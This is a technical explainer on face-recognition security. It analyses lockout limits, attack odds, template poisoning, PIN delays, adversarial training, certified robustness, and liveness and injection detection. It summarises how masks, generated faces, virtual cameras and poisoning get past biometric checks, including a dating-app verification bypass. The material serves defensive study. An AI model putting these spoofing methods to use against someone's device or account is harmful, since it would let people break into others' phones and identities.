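NIST's *Authenticator and Verifier Requirements* (SP 800-63B-4, July 2025) limits consecutive failed biometric logins to online services in two stages. After ten failures, the system must wait at least 30 seconds before each further attempt. After 100, it must disable biometric login and offer another method if the user already has one. The limits drop to five and 50 without presentation attack detection (PAD) that meets NIST's requirements, but NIST requires PAD for face recognition.

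| | Delay | Hard limit | Time limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Face ID | None stated | 5 failures | 48 hours without an unlock, or 156 hours without the passcode plus 4 without Face ID |
| Android, Class 3 | 30 seconds after 5 failures (recommended) | At most 20 failures | 72 hours since the PIN |
| Android, Classes 1 and 2 | 30 seconds after 5 failures (recommended) | 3 failures | 24 hours since the PIN, or 4 idle hours |
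| NIST, with PAD | 30 seconds before each try after 10 failures | 100 failures | Covered by separate rules |

A lockout also depends on what counts as a failure. Android counts a trial only if the picture was good enough and matched nobody, so a dark or blurred picture does not bring Ana closer to a lockout. The definition does not mention pictures that the liveness check rejects. If a manufacturer left these out of the count, an attacker could keep adjusting his mask for as long as he liked.

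### How much a limit reduces the attacker's chances

Let p be the chance that a single attempt succeeds. An attempt fails with probability 1 − p, and n attempts in a row all fail with probability (1 − p)^n. The chance of at least one success therefore follows the same formula as a gallery search:

**1 − (1 − p)^n**

When p is very small, this is almost exactly n × p. At Android's false accept rate (FAR) limit of 1 in 50,000, five random strangers together have about a 1 in 10,000 chance of opening a phone. At Apple's figure of 1 in a million, the chance is 1 in 200,000, or 1 in 100,000 if the owner has enrolled a second appearance.

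A delay without a hard limit gives much less protection, because it slows an attacker down but doesn't cap his total chance of success. A 30-second pause after every five tries still allows 14,400 tries a day. At a FAR of 1 in 50,000, the chance of a false accept is then 25% after one day and 87% after a week. The attacker would need thousands of different faces, and in practice would have to use pictures that also pass the liveness check.

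Current limits on failed attempts are low enough to stop random strangers but not a good fake. The table shows how these limits perform against a fake that works 7% of the time, the highest overall spoof acceptance rate (SAR) Android permits for Class 3 biometrics.

| Tries | Where the limit comes from | Random strangers, FAR 1 in 50,000 | A fake that works 7% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | Android, Classes 1 and 2 | 1 in 17,000 | 20% |
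| 5 | Face ID | 1 in 10,000 | 30% |
| 10 | NIST, before delays begin | 1 in 5,000 | 52% |
| 20 | Android, Class 3 | 1 in 2,500 | 77% |
| 100 | NIST, hard limit | 1 in 500 | 99.9% |

Under NIST's rules, the 90 delayed attempts take only 45 minutes. NIST also recommends a SAR below 7%, so a system that follows its guidance could still be almost certain to let this fake in within an hour. NIST's limits are upper bounds, and agencies can set lower ones. NIST allows biometrics only alongside a physical device, such as the user's phone, so the attacker would have to steal the device first.

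The Android figures show a similar mismatch. A Class 1 phone that accepts 30% of fakes gives an attacker a 66% chance of unlocking it in three tries, while a Class 3 phone that accepts 7% but allows all 20 tries gives a 77% chance. A manufacturer could reduce the Class 3 figure to 30% by allowing only five tries.

### When attempts are not independent

The formula assumes that every attempt has the same chance of success, whatever happened before. This is reasonable for five strangers chosen at random, but not for one stranger who tries five times. His face hardly changes between attempts, so if the phone rejects him once, it will probably reject him again. His overall chance of unlocking the phone is closer to 1 in 50,000 than to 1 in 10,000.

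The average FAR is a poor estimate of the risk from a relative. If Ana's sister looks enough like her to get in on one attempt in ten, five attempts in varying light and at varying angles give her a 41% chance of getting in at least once. Apple recommends that anyone concerned about such a match use a passcode.

With fakes, the result depends on whether the 7% applies equally to every victim. If a mask has a 7% chance on every attempt against every victim, five attempts give a 30% chance. But if it always works for 7% of victims and never for the rest, the chance stays at 7% however many attempts are made. Android's test procedure reports one average over all the people enrolled, so the published rate can't be used to tell which case applies. An attacker can also raise his chances with each attempt by changing the lighting or the angle after a failure. But a thief may use up his five attempts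 looking for the best position, which the testers find before they start counting.

### Why lockout does little against poisoning

Rejected attempts trigger a lockout, but a poisoning attack can succeed with very few rejections. Lovisotto and colleagues designed their attack to keep rejections rare because they expected a lockout rule like Face ID's. After their attacker practised on other people's templates, the system accepted his samples in 79% of cases with FaceNet, 83% with VGG16 and 82% with ResNet-50.

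At the lowest of these rates, the chance of five rejections in a row is:

**0.21⁵ = 0.0004, or about 1 in 2,400**

The true figure may well be lower, because after a rejection the attacker moves his next sample closer to the victim's face. If each unlock resets the count, he also gets five more tries.

NIST recommends such a reset, which is also convenient on a phone. Apple says users often need access more than a hundred times a day. If 5% of those attempts failed and only a PIN could reset the count, Ana would reach five failures about once a day.

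That might be acceptable, since Android already requires a daily PIN in Classes 1 and 2. It would hinder some poisoning attacks. An attacker who needs ten accepted samples and fails 21% of the time has a 15% chance of collecting five failures before he finishes, and a 48% chance of collecting three. Android's rules for Classes 1 and 2 list only the PIN, pattern or password as resetting the count of three. But a lockout would only interrupt him, because when Ana next enters her PIN, the count returns to zero while his earlier samples stay in her template, and he can continue.

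For the same reason, a time limit does not repair a poisoned template. Requiring Ana's PIN every 72 hours confirms that she has the phone at that moment, but it doesn't undo earlier changes to the template. The attacker can use his bare face again as soon as she unlocks the phone. Even if each try has only a 50% chance of passing, his chance of failing five times in a row is 1 in 32.

Lockout is far more useful against an attacker who does not know the network, because he rarely produces a sample that the system accepts. On an iPhone, he would usually use up his five tries and then have to wait until the owner had entered the passcode and he could get the phone again.

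### The PIN behind the face

After a lockout, the attacker can try to guess the PIN. Apple's *Passcodes and passwords* lists the delays an iPhone imposes after wrong passcodes: none after the third, 1 minute after the fourth, then 5 minutes, 15 minutes, 1 hour, 3 hours and 8 hours. The tenth wrong passcode disables the phone until someone connects it to a computer, or erases its contents if an optional setting is on.

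These delays add up to 12 hours and 21 minutes for ten guesses. If Ana picked her passcode at random, an attacker with ten guesses has a 1 in 1,000 chance of finding a four-digit one and a 1 in 100,000 chance of finding a six-digit one. Both chances are higher than the 1 in 200,000 chance that one of five random strangers would pass Face ID. People also choose predictable numbers, which is why NIST recommends a list of forbidden PINs such as 123456.

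The security of a short passcode depends almost entirely on the delays after failed attempts. Apple makes each guess take about 80 milliseconds to compute, so without any other limit, a program could try every four-digit passcode in 13 minutes and every six-digit one in 22 hours. The Secure Enclave therefore enforces the delays, and restarting the phone during a delay starts that delay again from the beginning. The TU Berlin team's attack on two laptops showed that someone who can reset a counter of failed attempts can avoid such delays.

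Android's mandatory delays are looser, starting at 30 seconds after the tenth wrong PIN and beginning to double after the fortieth, up to a day. Under these delays, a thief could make about 150 guesses in two weeks, giving a 1.5% chance of finding a random four-digit PIN. Under the longer delays that the Android Open Source Project strongly recommends, the thief could make 14 in the same period. The project also recommends allowing at most 20 wrong PINs in total and requiring PINs of at least six digits.

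An attacker cannot alternate between guessing the PIN and showing his face, because the phone must turn off biometrics once the PIN delays begin. He may still get a second set of biometric tries on a Class 3 fingerprint reader. When a Class 3 face sensor locks, the phone must also lock any Class 1 or 2 sensor, but locking a Class 3 fingerprint reader is only recommended. The rules also recommend, but do not require, running the code that limits biometric attempts in the isolated environment. If it runs elsewhere, an attacker who controls the operating system may be able to reset the count.

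The odds of guessing the PIN also leave out the risk that someone watches Ana type it. Every lockout makes her type it again, perhaps on a crowded train. Shorter time limits therefore protect a stolen phone better but give onlookers more chances to learn the PIN. Apple's argument for biometrics rests on the same trade-off, since people who rarely type a passcode will accept a longer one.

### Locking out the rightful user

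Anyone who picks up Ana's phone can lock Face ID by showing it the wrong face five times. She then has to type her passcode, which is a minor nuisance. Wrong passcodes can do more harm, especially if she has turned on the setting that erases the phone after ten failed attempts. The delays between attempts protect her here too, because a child would need more than 12 hours to reach the tenth. Repeating the same wrong passcode does not count towards the limit.

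Ana can also lock herself out. If each of her attempts had an independent 10% chance of failing, three in a row would all fail once in 1,000 times, and five in a row once in 100,000. But failures cluster, because sunglasses or bad light that cause one rejection will probably cause the next. Lockouts therefore mostly affect people the system already recognises poorly, such as those with dark skin in underexposed images.

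An attacker can remotely lock people out of accounts on a server. NIST sets a general limit of 100 consecutive failures for each login method on an account, after which the service must disable that method and the customer must register it again. NIST chose 100 to balance the chance of a correct guess against the trouble of recovering an account. It warns that attackers may use the limit to lock out the rightful user, and it requires services to offer every user a login method that does not use biometrics.

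A low limit on a server can also interrupt an attack like the one on Amazon Rekognition. If a bank counted each score below its threshold as a failed login, a limit of ten would interrupt the attack early, while a limit of 100 could let it finish.

### Many accounts, or no account at all

An attacker who doesn't care whose account he enters can avoid a per-account limit on failed attempts by trying each account only once, so that none records more than one failure. If a service has a false match rate of one in 10,000, the highest NIST permits, and he shows his own face to 10,000 accounts, he has a 63% chance of entering at least one.

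The service can detect this only by counting failures across all accounts, or for each device and network address. NIST's requirement for a physical device blocks the simplest version of the attack, because the attacker would need thousands of stolen phones. NIST also recommends comparing faces on the user's own device, on the grounds that a central server allows larger-scale attacks.

In identification, visitors don't claim an identity, so the system can't link a failed attempt to an account. Suppose an office door compares each visitor with 1,000 employees, at a FAR of 1 in 50,000 per comparison. If the comparisons are independent, a stranger has a 2% chance of getting in, and the chance that at least one of five strangers gets in is nearly 10%. The reader could stop working for a minute after five failures, but that would also keep employees out. If it required a badge first, it would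 compare each visitor with only one template, and it could lock the badge holder's account after repeated failures. The chance that at least one of five strangers gets in would fall to about 1 in 10,000.

A guard can replace a counter of failed attempts. According to Eurosmart, European guidelines from 2015 allow automated border gates a FAR of 0.1%, which is 50 times Android's limit. A border officer can deal with a traveller whom the gate refuses, and would notice someone who kept coming back.

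Lockout has no effect on someone who wants to avoid recognition. He succeeds when the system finds no match, and there is no reason for the system to count that as a failed attempt.

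## Adversarial training of face recognition networks

Lockout limits how many attempts an attacker gets, and engineers use adversarial training to make each attempt less likely to succeed. They alter training images so that the network misclassifies them, then adjust the network until it classifies them correctly.

### What the attacker wants and what he knows

An adversarial example achieves impersonation if its embedding lies within the threshold distance τ of the target's template, and evasion (also called dodging or obfuscation) if it lies further than τ from the attacker's own template. Lowering τ therefore makes impersonation harder and evasion easier.

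Attacks also differ in what the attacker knows about the network. In a white-box attack, he has its weights, the millions of numbers set during training, and can calculate how each pixel affects the embedding. In a black-box attack, he lacks the weights, but he can prepare the image on a network of his own and hope that it also works on the target, or send images to the target system and use the scores it returns. Kilany and Mahfouz describe a case in between, in which the attacker uses the weights once, to train an image generator, and does not need them again. This case matters for phones because, if a maker ships the same network to every customer, weights extracted from one phone help an attacker against all the others.

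Tiny changes can fool a network because an image has so many values to change. A colour picture of 112 by 112 pixels contains 37,632 brightness values, each between 0 and 255. Suppose a network tells Ana from a stranger by one strong clue, worth 20 levels of brightness, and 100 weak clues, worth 1 level each. If an attacker shifts every value by 2 levels, the strong clue shrinks from 20 to 18, but each weak clue reverses, and their total goes from +100 to −100. The weak clues outweigh the strong one, so the network now gets the answer wrong, though a person would hardly notice a difference in the picture.

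### One step of adversarial training

The objective has a maximum inside a minimum:

**minimise over w: average of [ maximum over |η| ≤ ε of L(f(x + η), y) ]**

The symbol w stands for the weights, x for a training image, y for the person it shows and η (eta) for the change to the image. The budget ε (epsilon) is the most that any single value in the image may change. L is the loss, a number that is high when the network gets the person wrong. The inner maximisation finds the change within the budget that gives the highest loss, and the outer minimisation finds the weights that make this highest loss as low as possible.

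Yang, Yang and colleagues (2020), in *RobFR*, a large test of attacks and defences for face recognition, used a budget of 8 levels. One training step went as follows:

1. The software takes a small batch of training photographs.
2. For each photograph, it works out whether raising or lowering each value would increase the loss, and moves the value one level that way. It does this nine times, never going more than 8 levels from the original.
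3. It calculates the loss on the altered photographs, still labelled with the right people, and adjusts the weights slightly to reduce it.

The software then moves to the next batch and has to search again, because the weights have changed. The search in the second step uses projected gradient descent (PGD). Each of its nine rounds takes about as much computation as an ordinary training step, so the whole procedure takes roughly ten times as much as ordinary training.

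In the example with one strong clue, adversarial training makes the network rely on the strong clue and ignore the weak ones. Because the weak clues help to tell people apart in ordinary photographs, ignoring them makes the network less accurate on unaltered images.

A variant called TRADES lets engineers choose how much accuracy to give up. *SORA* sets out its loss, which has two parts:

**L(f(x), y) + β × maximum over |η| ≤ ε of D(f(x), f(x + η))**

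D measures how far the network's output shifts when the image changes. The first part penalises mistakes on the unaltered image, and the second penalises this shift. A larger β (beta) makes the network more robust but less accurate. *SORA* (2026) set β to 6, as the method's inventors advised, in its experiments on small pictures of animals and vehicles.

### Why faces are harder than ordinary images

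An ordinary image classifier picks from the same fixed list of categories, such as cat or lorry, in training and in use. A face network uses such a list only during training, when it learns to identify the people in its training set. Engineers then drop the list and keep the embeddings. As *DiffMI* (2025) notes, this lets a system enrol new people without retraining, and commercial services from Microsoft, Amazon and Google work this way.

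During training, the search for the worst change therefore pushes each image away from one person on the list and towards others on it. In use, the attacker aims at the template of Ana, who was never on the list, so any resistance the network has learned must carry over to people it has never seen. Success is also different in use, because the attacker has to move a distance across τ, which the operator usually chooses after training.

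The missing list of categories is also an obstacle to mathematical guarantees of robustness. In *Towards Certifiably Robust Face Recognition*, Paik, Kim and colleagues (2024) point out that earlier methods for proving robustness analyse the score a classifier gives to each category. A face recognition network in use does not produce these scores.

### The results from 2020

Yang and colleagues tested 15 ordinary networks, nine defended ones and two commercial services, from Microsoft and Tencent. For the networks, they searched for the smallest change that would reverse each decision on Labeled Faces in the Wild (LFW), a standard collection of photographs. The table gives the median change in brightness levels found by a white-box attack that works in small steps.

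| Networks | Accuracy on unaltered images | Change needed for evasion | Change needed for impersonation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 ordinary networks | 98.2–99.7% | 1.1–1.8 | 0.8–1.4 |
| 3 with an input filter | 99.4–99.6% | 2.0–4.6 | 1.1–4.8 |
| 6 with adversarial training | 85.0–91.3% | 9.8–10.6 | 10.0–12.7 |

After adversarial training, an attack had to change pixel values by about 10 levels to succeed, up from under 2 and slightly more than the 8 levels used in training. Some of this resistance carried over to attacks that limit the total change to the image instead of the change to each pixel value. The strongest of those attacks needed changes about two to six times as large to fool the adversarially trained networks as to fool the ordinary ones.

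Nothing else that Yang and colleagues tested improved robustness nearly as much as adversarial training. ArcFace and CosFace, two training losses known for high accuracy, gave no clear gain. Larger networks resisted attacks better than the small ones designed for mobile devices, but the gap between the weakest and strongest ordinary networks was less than a factor of two. Adversarial examples transferred most easily between networks of similar design, so if a product is built on a popular public network, a black-box attacker can use that network to develop attacks. Yang and colleagues judged that neither commercial service performed acceptably under attack.

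For 14 of the 15 ordinary networks, impersonation needed a smaller change than evasion, probably because the researchers set each network's threshold where it was most accurate on LFW. A phone uses a much stricter threshold, so impersonating its owner should take a larger change than the table shows, and evading recognition should take a smaller one.

### Errors at one false accept in a million

The best ordinary networks reached 99.7% accuracy, so an accuracy of 91.3% means 29 times as many errors (8.7% compared with 0.3%). If those errors fall equally on genuine pairs and pairs of strangers, the network accepts about one stranger in 11. A system designed for one false accept in a million has to reduce that rate by a factor of 87,000, which it can only do by rejecting many more genuine attempts.

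*Non-Adaptive Adversarial Face Generation* (Kim, Paik et al., 2025) measured part of this drop in accuracy on four of the adversarially trained networks. The last column in the table extends these measurements to a false match rate of one in a million, assuming that similarity scores follow a bell curve for both genuine pairs and strangers.

| Training method and loss | FAR at the most accurate threshold | Genuine pairs refused there | Refused at FAR 0.1% | Refused at one in a million (estimate) |
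|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD, ArcFace | 7.2% | 15.8% | 61.1% | 94% |
| PGD, CosFace | 9.7% | 16.0% | 71.5% | 98% |
| TRADES, ArcFace | 16.6% | 40.5% | 87.2% | 99% |
| TRADES, CosFace | 8.7% | 11.5% | 48.1% | 86% |

The estimates are rough, partly because LFW has only 3,000 pairs of strangers, so a FAR of 0.1% means three false accepts. A stricter threshold can never accept more genuine pairs, so if the measurements at 0.1% are about right, even the best of these networks would refuse nearly half of genuine attempts, and probably far more, at a FAR of one in a million. At an 86% refusal rate, Ana would fail five times in a row in 47% of cases, even if each attempt were independent, and a phone with Face ID's limit would then ask for her passcode. Even algorithms well below the top of NIST's ranking miss only about 1% of genuine pairs at a FAR of one in a million.

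A maker could keep a looser threshold to avoid refusing Ana. But at its most accurate threshold, the first network in the table accepts 7.2% of strangers, about 3,600 times Android's limit. An attacker could then get in without adversarial examples by having a few friends try their own faces.

These four networks were trained on CASIA-WebFace, which holds about half a million photographs, while newer training sets hold tens of millions. More data would probably reduce the loss, but it is hard to tell by how much because few studies have repeated the experiment on face datasets of modern size.

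### Newer losses, larger networks and fine-tuning

Adversarial training has advanced further on ordinary images than in face recognition. *VanillaBench* (2026) compared adversarially trained networks with the most accurate standard ones. On ImageNet, a collection with 1,000 categories, the adversarially trained networks classified 50% to 84% of unaltered images correctly, against 93.58% for the best standard network. MeanSparse Swin-L, a large network and one of the strongest adversarially trained ones, scored 78.80% on unaltered images and 62.12% under attack with a budget of 4 levels. The loss of accuracy remained substantial in comparison with a standard network of the same design, so older architectures do not fully explain it.

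Fine-tuning may reduce the drawbacks of adversarial training. Engineers take a trained network and train it a little further on altered images, rather than training one from scratch. *Anchored Rank-Adversarial Fine-Tuning of Pretrained Visual Place Recognition Models* (2026) tried this on place recognition networks, which, like face networks, compare embeddings to find the stored photograph most like a new one. It measured how often the top result was right.

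After only three passes through the training data, plain adversarial fine-tuning had lowered one network's performance on unaltered images by 9.5 percentage points, compared with 2.2 points for the new method, ARAFT. Later, when the drop under ARAFT had reached 4.6 points, the network found the right place in 47.3% of searches under attack. With plain adversarial fine-tuning, the network exceeded that rate only after the drop reached 14.3 points, though it eventually reached 56.1%. Results on a second network were similar.

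If the same method worked as well for faces, it would cut the loss of accuracy by about two thirds. A loss of 4.6 points would still be too much for a border gate or a phone, where good systems wrongly reject at most about one genuine attempt in a hundred.

Adversarial training did poorly in the most direct recent test on faces, a competition described in *Adversarial Attack Challenge for Secure Face Recognition 2025* (Tremoço, Medvedev and colleagues, 2025). The competition used 11,000 image pairs of the same person, 100,000 pairs of different people, and attack images prepared on a network that none of the entrants used. Of the four published entries for robust recognition, the only one with adversarial training came last. Its equal error rate (EER) on unaltered images was 39%, compared with 50% for random guessing and 4% for the winner, which simply blurred its input.

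A 39% error rate suggests that this network had barely learned to recognise faces, so the result mostly shows how hard adversarial training is to get right. Attacks that added fine noise raised its EER only to 40–41%, but the winner's EER under the same attacks was just 4–12%. An accurate network that attacks damage somewhat is more useful to an operator than an inaccurate one that they cannot make much worse.

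### Certified robustness

All the figures above depend on the attack the testers chose. Against one of the adversarially trained networks, an attack that takes a single large step needed a change of 12.9 levels, and one that takes many small steps needed 10.3. A stronger attack might need less. Certification removes this dependence by proving that no change below a certain size can alter the decision, however much computing power the attacker has. *Lipschitz Thinking* (2026), a review of one family of such methods, defines certified accuracy as the share of test images that the network classifies correctly and for which the proof covers changes up to a chosen size. The network's true robustness to changes of that size is at least as high as this figure.

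Paik and colleagues brought certification to face recognition with a 1-Lipschitz network, one whose output never moves further than its input. If the image changes by a total distance r, the output arrow's tip moves by at most r. (The total distance is the square root of the sum of all the squared changes, with brightness on a scale from 0 to 1.)

Simple geometry shows what this guarantees. Let R be the length of the arrow before the system scales it to length 1. Moving the tip by r can turn the arrow by at most the angle whose sine is r/R. Suppose Ana's image lies at an angle θ (theta) from her template, and the system accepts anything up to a larger angle, θₘ. The system will still accept her image as long as:

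**r < R × sin(θₘ − θ)**

If the limit is 70°, Ana's image is at 50° and the arrow has length 1, r can be up to 0.34. Spread evenly over 37,632 values, that is a change of less than half a brightness level in each, so the guarantee is almost useless. With an arrow ten times as long, the guarantee would cover about 4.5 levels. According to the slides for the paper, the certified size is proportional to the arrow's length. Paik and colleagues found that applying an existing training method to a typical face recognition system gave only very small guarantees, and they designed another method that gives larger ones.

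Their network also keeps more of its accuracy. At a FAR of 0.1% it accepts 84% of genuine pairs, compared with 52% for the best of the four adversarially trained networks. The comparison is loose because their network differs in design and training data. It would still refuse one genuine attempt in six, and at a FAR of one in a million, extrapolated in the same way as before, the refusal rate would be around 44%.

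Network size may not remain an obstacle to certification. *LipNeXt*, a design for 1-Lipschitz networks with billions of weights, set new records for certified accuracy on general images. Nobody appears to have built a certified face recognition network of that size.

A certificate can also fail because its proof assumes exact arithmetic, while chips round their numbers. *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution* (Murray, 2026) reports cases in which a formally verified program issued a certificate that did not hold when the network ran with rounding. It also shows that someone who controls the weights can obtain false certificates for ordinary test images, which matters to anyone who buys a network from an untrusted supplier. The paper's method restores the guarantee by accounting for the rounding separately.

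### Which defended networks resisted generated faces

A 2025 paper by Kim and colleagues, four of whom had helped design the certified network, tested it against an attack that its guarantee does not cover. The attack generates a new face rather than slightly altering a photograph. This face looks like someone other than the target, such as a person of another sex, but its embedding is close to the target's. The attacker either uses 100 similarity scores from the target system or uses none and relies on the attack transferring from their own network.

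The table shows the share of generated faces that the five defended networks accepted as the target. Each range covers five kinds of generated face.

| Network | Similarity threshold at FAR 0.1% | Success with scores | Success without scores | Without scores, at the most accurate threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD, ArcFace | 0.59 | 0% | 0.5–4% | 9–40% |
| PGD, CosFace | 0.48 | 0% | 0.2–1% | 7–22% |
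| TRADES, ArcFace | 0.92 | 0% | 1–12% | 47–83% |
| TRADES, CosFace | 0.77 | 0% | 0.4–2% | 4–20% |
| Certified network | 0.23 | 76–91% | 12–39% | 32–67% |

At the strict threshold, all four adversarially trained networks resisted the generated faces, but the certified network did not. The certificate covers small changes to a given photograph, and a generated face is a different photograph, so this result does not contradict it.

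The zeros overstate the four networks' resistance, because at that threshold the networks also refuse between 48% and 87% of genuine pairs. A network that refuses most images of the right person will refuse most imitations too. At looser thresholds, the networks accept more genuine pairs but also many more of the generated faces.

Kim and colleagues suspect another reason, which is that the similarity scores misled the attacker. His own network was an ordinary one, and adversarial training gives scores an unusual distribution, which explains the high thresholds. He did better without scores against these four networks, although scores helped him greatly against the certified network. If this explanation is right, an attacker who practised on an adversarially trained network might do somewhat better against them.

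The researchers also tried a defence that uses no altered images. By their analysis, the number of scores an attacker needs grows with the square of the similarity threshold, so doubling the threshold would quadruple that number. Raising the threshold on a finished network would reject too many genuine users, so they trained a network with a new loss that pulls images of the same person closer together. This raised the network's natural threshold from about 0.2 to about 0.3. Generated faces matched their target 97% to 100% of the time on two ordinary networks, but only 2.5% to 15.5% of the time on the new one. The network was a first prototype, tested against an attack its designers knew well, but this defence addresses generated faces more directly than a pixel budget does.

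### Changes that a pixel budget leaves out

Adversarial training with a budget of 8 levels prepares a network for faint noise over the whole picture, but coloured glasses change a small part of it by a hundred levels or more. Make-up, a beard, a turned head and the generated faces also go far beyond the budget. In the 2025 competition, a grid of black lines over the face prevented the winning entry from recognising it in 71% of cases, and the adversarially trained entry in 54%. Tremoço and colleagues therefore want future adversarial training to include such patterns.

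Pérez, Alfarra and colleagues (2022), in *Towards Assessing and Characterizing the Semantic Robustness of Face Recognition*, replaced the limit on pixel changes with limits on changes to visible features. They used a face generator with five adjustable settings (pose, age, gender, smile and eyeglasses) and limited each so that the face should still look like the same person. They then searched within these limits for a version that the network no longer recognised. In one example, the network matched a slightly changed picture of a woman more closely to another woman than to the original picture.

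They also certified networks against such changes using randomised smoothing, which adds random variations to the settings many times and takes the most common answer. If that answer's margin over the others is large enough, no adjustment below a certain size can change it. The guarantee covers only faces that the generator can produce with those five settings, so it would not extend to glasses with a printed pattern.

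Adversarial training with a pixel budget also suits some systems better than others. Faint noise rarely survives printing and a camera, so an attacker can use it reliably only where he can submit an image file or inject one in place of the camera's signal. A bank that opens accounts from uploaded photographs is therefore more exposed than a phone whose camera signs its images, and the phone's maker has more reason to worry about glasses and masks. For the same reason, this training may do little against template poisoning. The attacker in the study by Lovisotto and colleagues wore coloured glasses, and the three networks he faced had ordinary training, so it is not known how much adversarial training would have slowed him.

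Attackers can fool face verification on dating apps without presenting a fake to the camera. Kim and colleagues generated faces from their own selfies and used them as profile pictures on Bumble, Badoo and Tinder. They then showed their real faces in the apps' live checks and received verification badges, although the people in the profiles looked quite different and in some cases were of another sex. A liveness check would not have detected the attack, because the only false image was the profile picture.

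### Do vendors use adversarial training?

Published research does not show whether any vendor uses adversarial training for its face network. Yang and colleagues did not know how the Microsoft and Tencent services worked or what data those services were trained on. Kim and colleagues saw only the scores that Amazon and Tencent returned. Up to 99% of their generated faces passed at Amazon's default threshold, but this does not rule out adversarial training with a pixel budget, which is not designed for generated faces.

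The leading algorithms in NIST's test miss about 1% of genuine pairs at a false match rate of one in a million, so they cannot have lost as much accuracy as the adversarially trained networks from 2020 did. They have therefore almost certainly not had adversarial training of that strength. They may have had a milder form, or vendors may use a separate, adversarially trained network in their products.

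Marketing terms such as "robust" or "attack-resistant" do not establish whether a vendor adversarially trained its face recognition network, and more specific statements often concern something else. Apple, for example, describes an additional neural network trained to spot and resist spoofing with photos and masks. This documents a liveness check, but not how Apple trained the network that computes the embeddings. To document adversarial training, a vendor would have to state which changes it trained against, how large they were, and the false reject rate before and after training at the FAR its customers use.

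Customers can't easily check how well a face recognition system withstands adversarial inputs. Zhang and Sun (2025) note in *A Test Suite for Efficient Robustness Evaluation of Face Recognition Systems* that testing someone else's system with current attacks takes considerable effort and expertise, and that formal analysis is extremely slow. According to Tremoço and colleagues, NIST's public benchmark does not explicitly cover adversarial examples.

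## Checking that the input is a live, unaltered face

Adversarial training reduces accuracy because it changes the recognition network. A manufacturer can instead leave that network alone and check each image before the network compares it with a template. Presentation attack detection (PAD) looks for photographs, screens and masks in front of the camera. Other checks look for video that never came from the camera, or for faint changes to the pixels.

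### Depth, infrared light and PAD networks

A depth camera measures the shape of whatever is in front of it. Face ID projects infrared dots onto the face and photographs them from a point slightly to one side of the projector. Because of that gap, a dot's position in the picture depends on how far away the surface is:

**shift = f × b / z**

Here z is the distance to the surface, b is the gap between projector and camera, and f is the camera's focal length in pixels. Suppose f is 600 pixels and b is 2 cm. A dot on the tip of Ana's nose, 30 cm away, shifts by 40 pixels, and a dot on her ear, 40 cm away, shifts by 30. On a flat photograph held straight in front of the camera, every dot shifts by the same amount. Tilting the photograph makes the shift change evenly from one side to the other, without the larger shift in the middle that a real nose causes.

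A well-made mask has the right shape, so a depth check alone may not detect it. Infrared images add information about the material, because skin reflects infrared light differently from many inks and plastics. Most phone screens emit very little infrared light, so a video of a face on a screen looks dark to an infrared camera. Face ID projects its own infrared light, so it can work in total darkness.

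A presentation attack detection (PAD) network is a classifier trained on images of live faces and of fakes. It learns to detect traces of a fake, such as the texture of paper, the pixel grid of a screen or the edge of a mask, and scores each new image. Apple runs a PAD network alongside its face-matching networks, which it trained on more than a billion images, including infrared and depth images. A PAD network can miss a fake unlike any in its training data.

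An ordinary camera can be enough if the PAD network is good. *Why using face unlock on a phone could be risking your data*, Speight's investigation for the British consumer group Which?, reports that Google's Pixel 8, 9 and 10 have no depth camera but meet Android's Class 3 requirements through machine learning.

Apple has been more cautious with the folding iPhone Duo, which lacks Face ID's sensors. In November 2026, test versions of iOS 27.3 added a face unlock that uses the Duo's outer front camera. According to reports collected by Tsai (2026) in *iOS 27.3*, it can only unlock the phone, not approve payments or open saved passwords, and it stops working after 45 minutes of inactivity. These restrictions show that Apple does not treat the feature as equal to Face ID. A Chinese news item, 快科技's *博主实测翻车* (2026), reports that a blogger unlocked a Duo with a photograph, but one person's video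 of unfinished software is weak evidence.

### Attention checks and challenges

Face ID normally also checks that the user's eyes are open and directed at the phone. This prevents someone from unlocking a phone by holding it in front of its sleeping owner, whose face would pass every test of shape and material. Checking for a blink is weaker, because a person can blink behind a printed paper mask with eye holes. Android's test guidance includes masks of this kind.

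*Robustness of Presentation Attack Detection in Remote Identity Validation Scenarios* (Howard, Plesh and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes passive presentation attack detection (PAD), which examines images the camera has already taken, from active PAD, which requires the user to do something, such as blink or turn their head. *Face Presentation Attack Detection* (2022) describes a challenge that needs no movement, in which the screen changes colour and the software looks for matching reflections on the face.

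If colours are flashed at the face in a random order, their reflections show whether the video was made during this session. With four colours and six flashes there are 4⁶ = 4,096 possible orders, so an old recording would match about once in 4,096 attempts. The reflections also reveal some of the face's shape, though strong sunlight can make them too faint to detect. Turning the head tests shape as well, because the nose then hides part of the far cheek, which doesn't happen when a flat photograph is turned.

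A live face swap can follow such instructions. The attacker turns his own head, and software redraws his face as Ana's. *Not All Challenges Are Equal* (2026) tested randomly chosen gestures in 108 live sessions, some with genuine users and some with face swaps. Adding gestures to a passive detector improved detection overall, but some gestures gave little or no benefit against particular attacks. The face swaps also took longer to satisfy the system, so response time could be another clue. But a strict time limit would reject genuine users who are slow to follow instructions.

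| Check | What it measures | What may still pass |
|---|---|---|
| Depth camera | Shape of the surface | A mask with the right shape |
| Infrared camera | How the surface reflects infrared light | A mask made of skin-like material |
| PAD network on ordinary images | Visible traces of paper, screens or masks | Fakes unlike those in the training data |
| Echoes from the phone's speaker | Shape, from reflected sound | A mask with the right shape |
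| Attention check | Whether the eyes are open and directed at the device | A fake with convincing eyes |
| Coloured light | Whether reflections follow a random sequence | A face swap that reproduces the lighting |
| Head movement | Response to an instruction, and shape | A live face swap |

The echo method comes from Echo-FAS, a research system that Kilany and Mahfouz describe. It needs only a speaker and a microphone, which every phone has.

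### Remote identity checks and injected video

When someone opens a bank account online, the camera belongs to the applicant, who may be the attacker. An iPhone's camera signs its images for the Secure Enclave, but a bank that receives video through a web page usually has no such signature to check. *Virtual camera detection* (2025) describes how attackers exploit this by sending recorded or synthetic video straight into the verification process, often using a virtual camera, a program that other software treats as a real camera.

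Presentation attack detection (PAD) may miss a genuine recording of Ana that is injected into the system, because the recording contains no paper, screen or mask. Injection attack detection therefore examines how the video reached the system. It can look for signs of a virtual camera, such as the camera's reported name or unusual timing between frames. A banking app can also use the phone's protected hardware to check that nobody has modified the app or the operating system.

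*Selfie-Capture Dynamics as an Auxiliary Signal Against Deepfakes and Injection Attacks* (2026) studies another clue, the movement of the phone while the user takes the selfie. A handheld phone shakes and tilts, and its motion sensors record this. If the sensors record no movement but the video appears to come from a moving phone, the mismatch suggests an attack.

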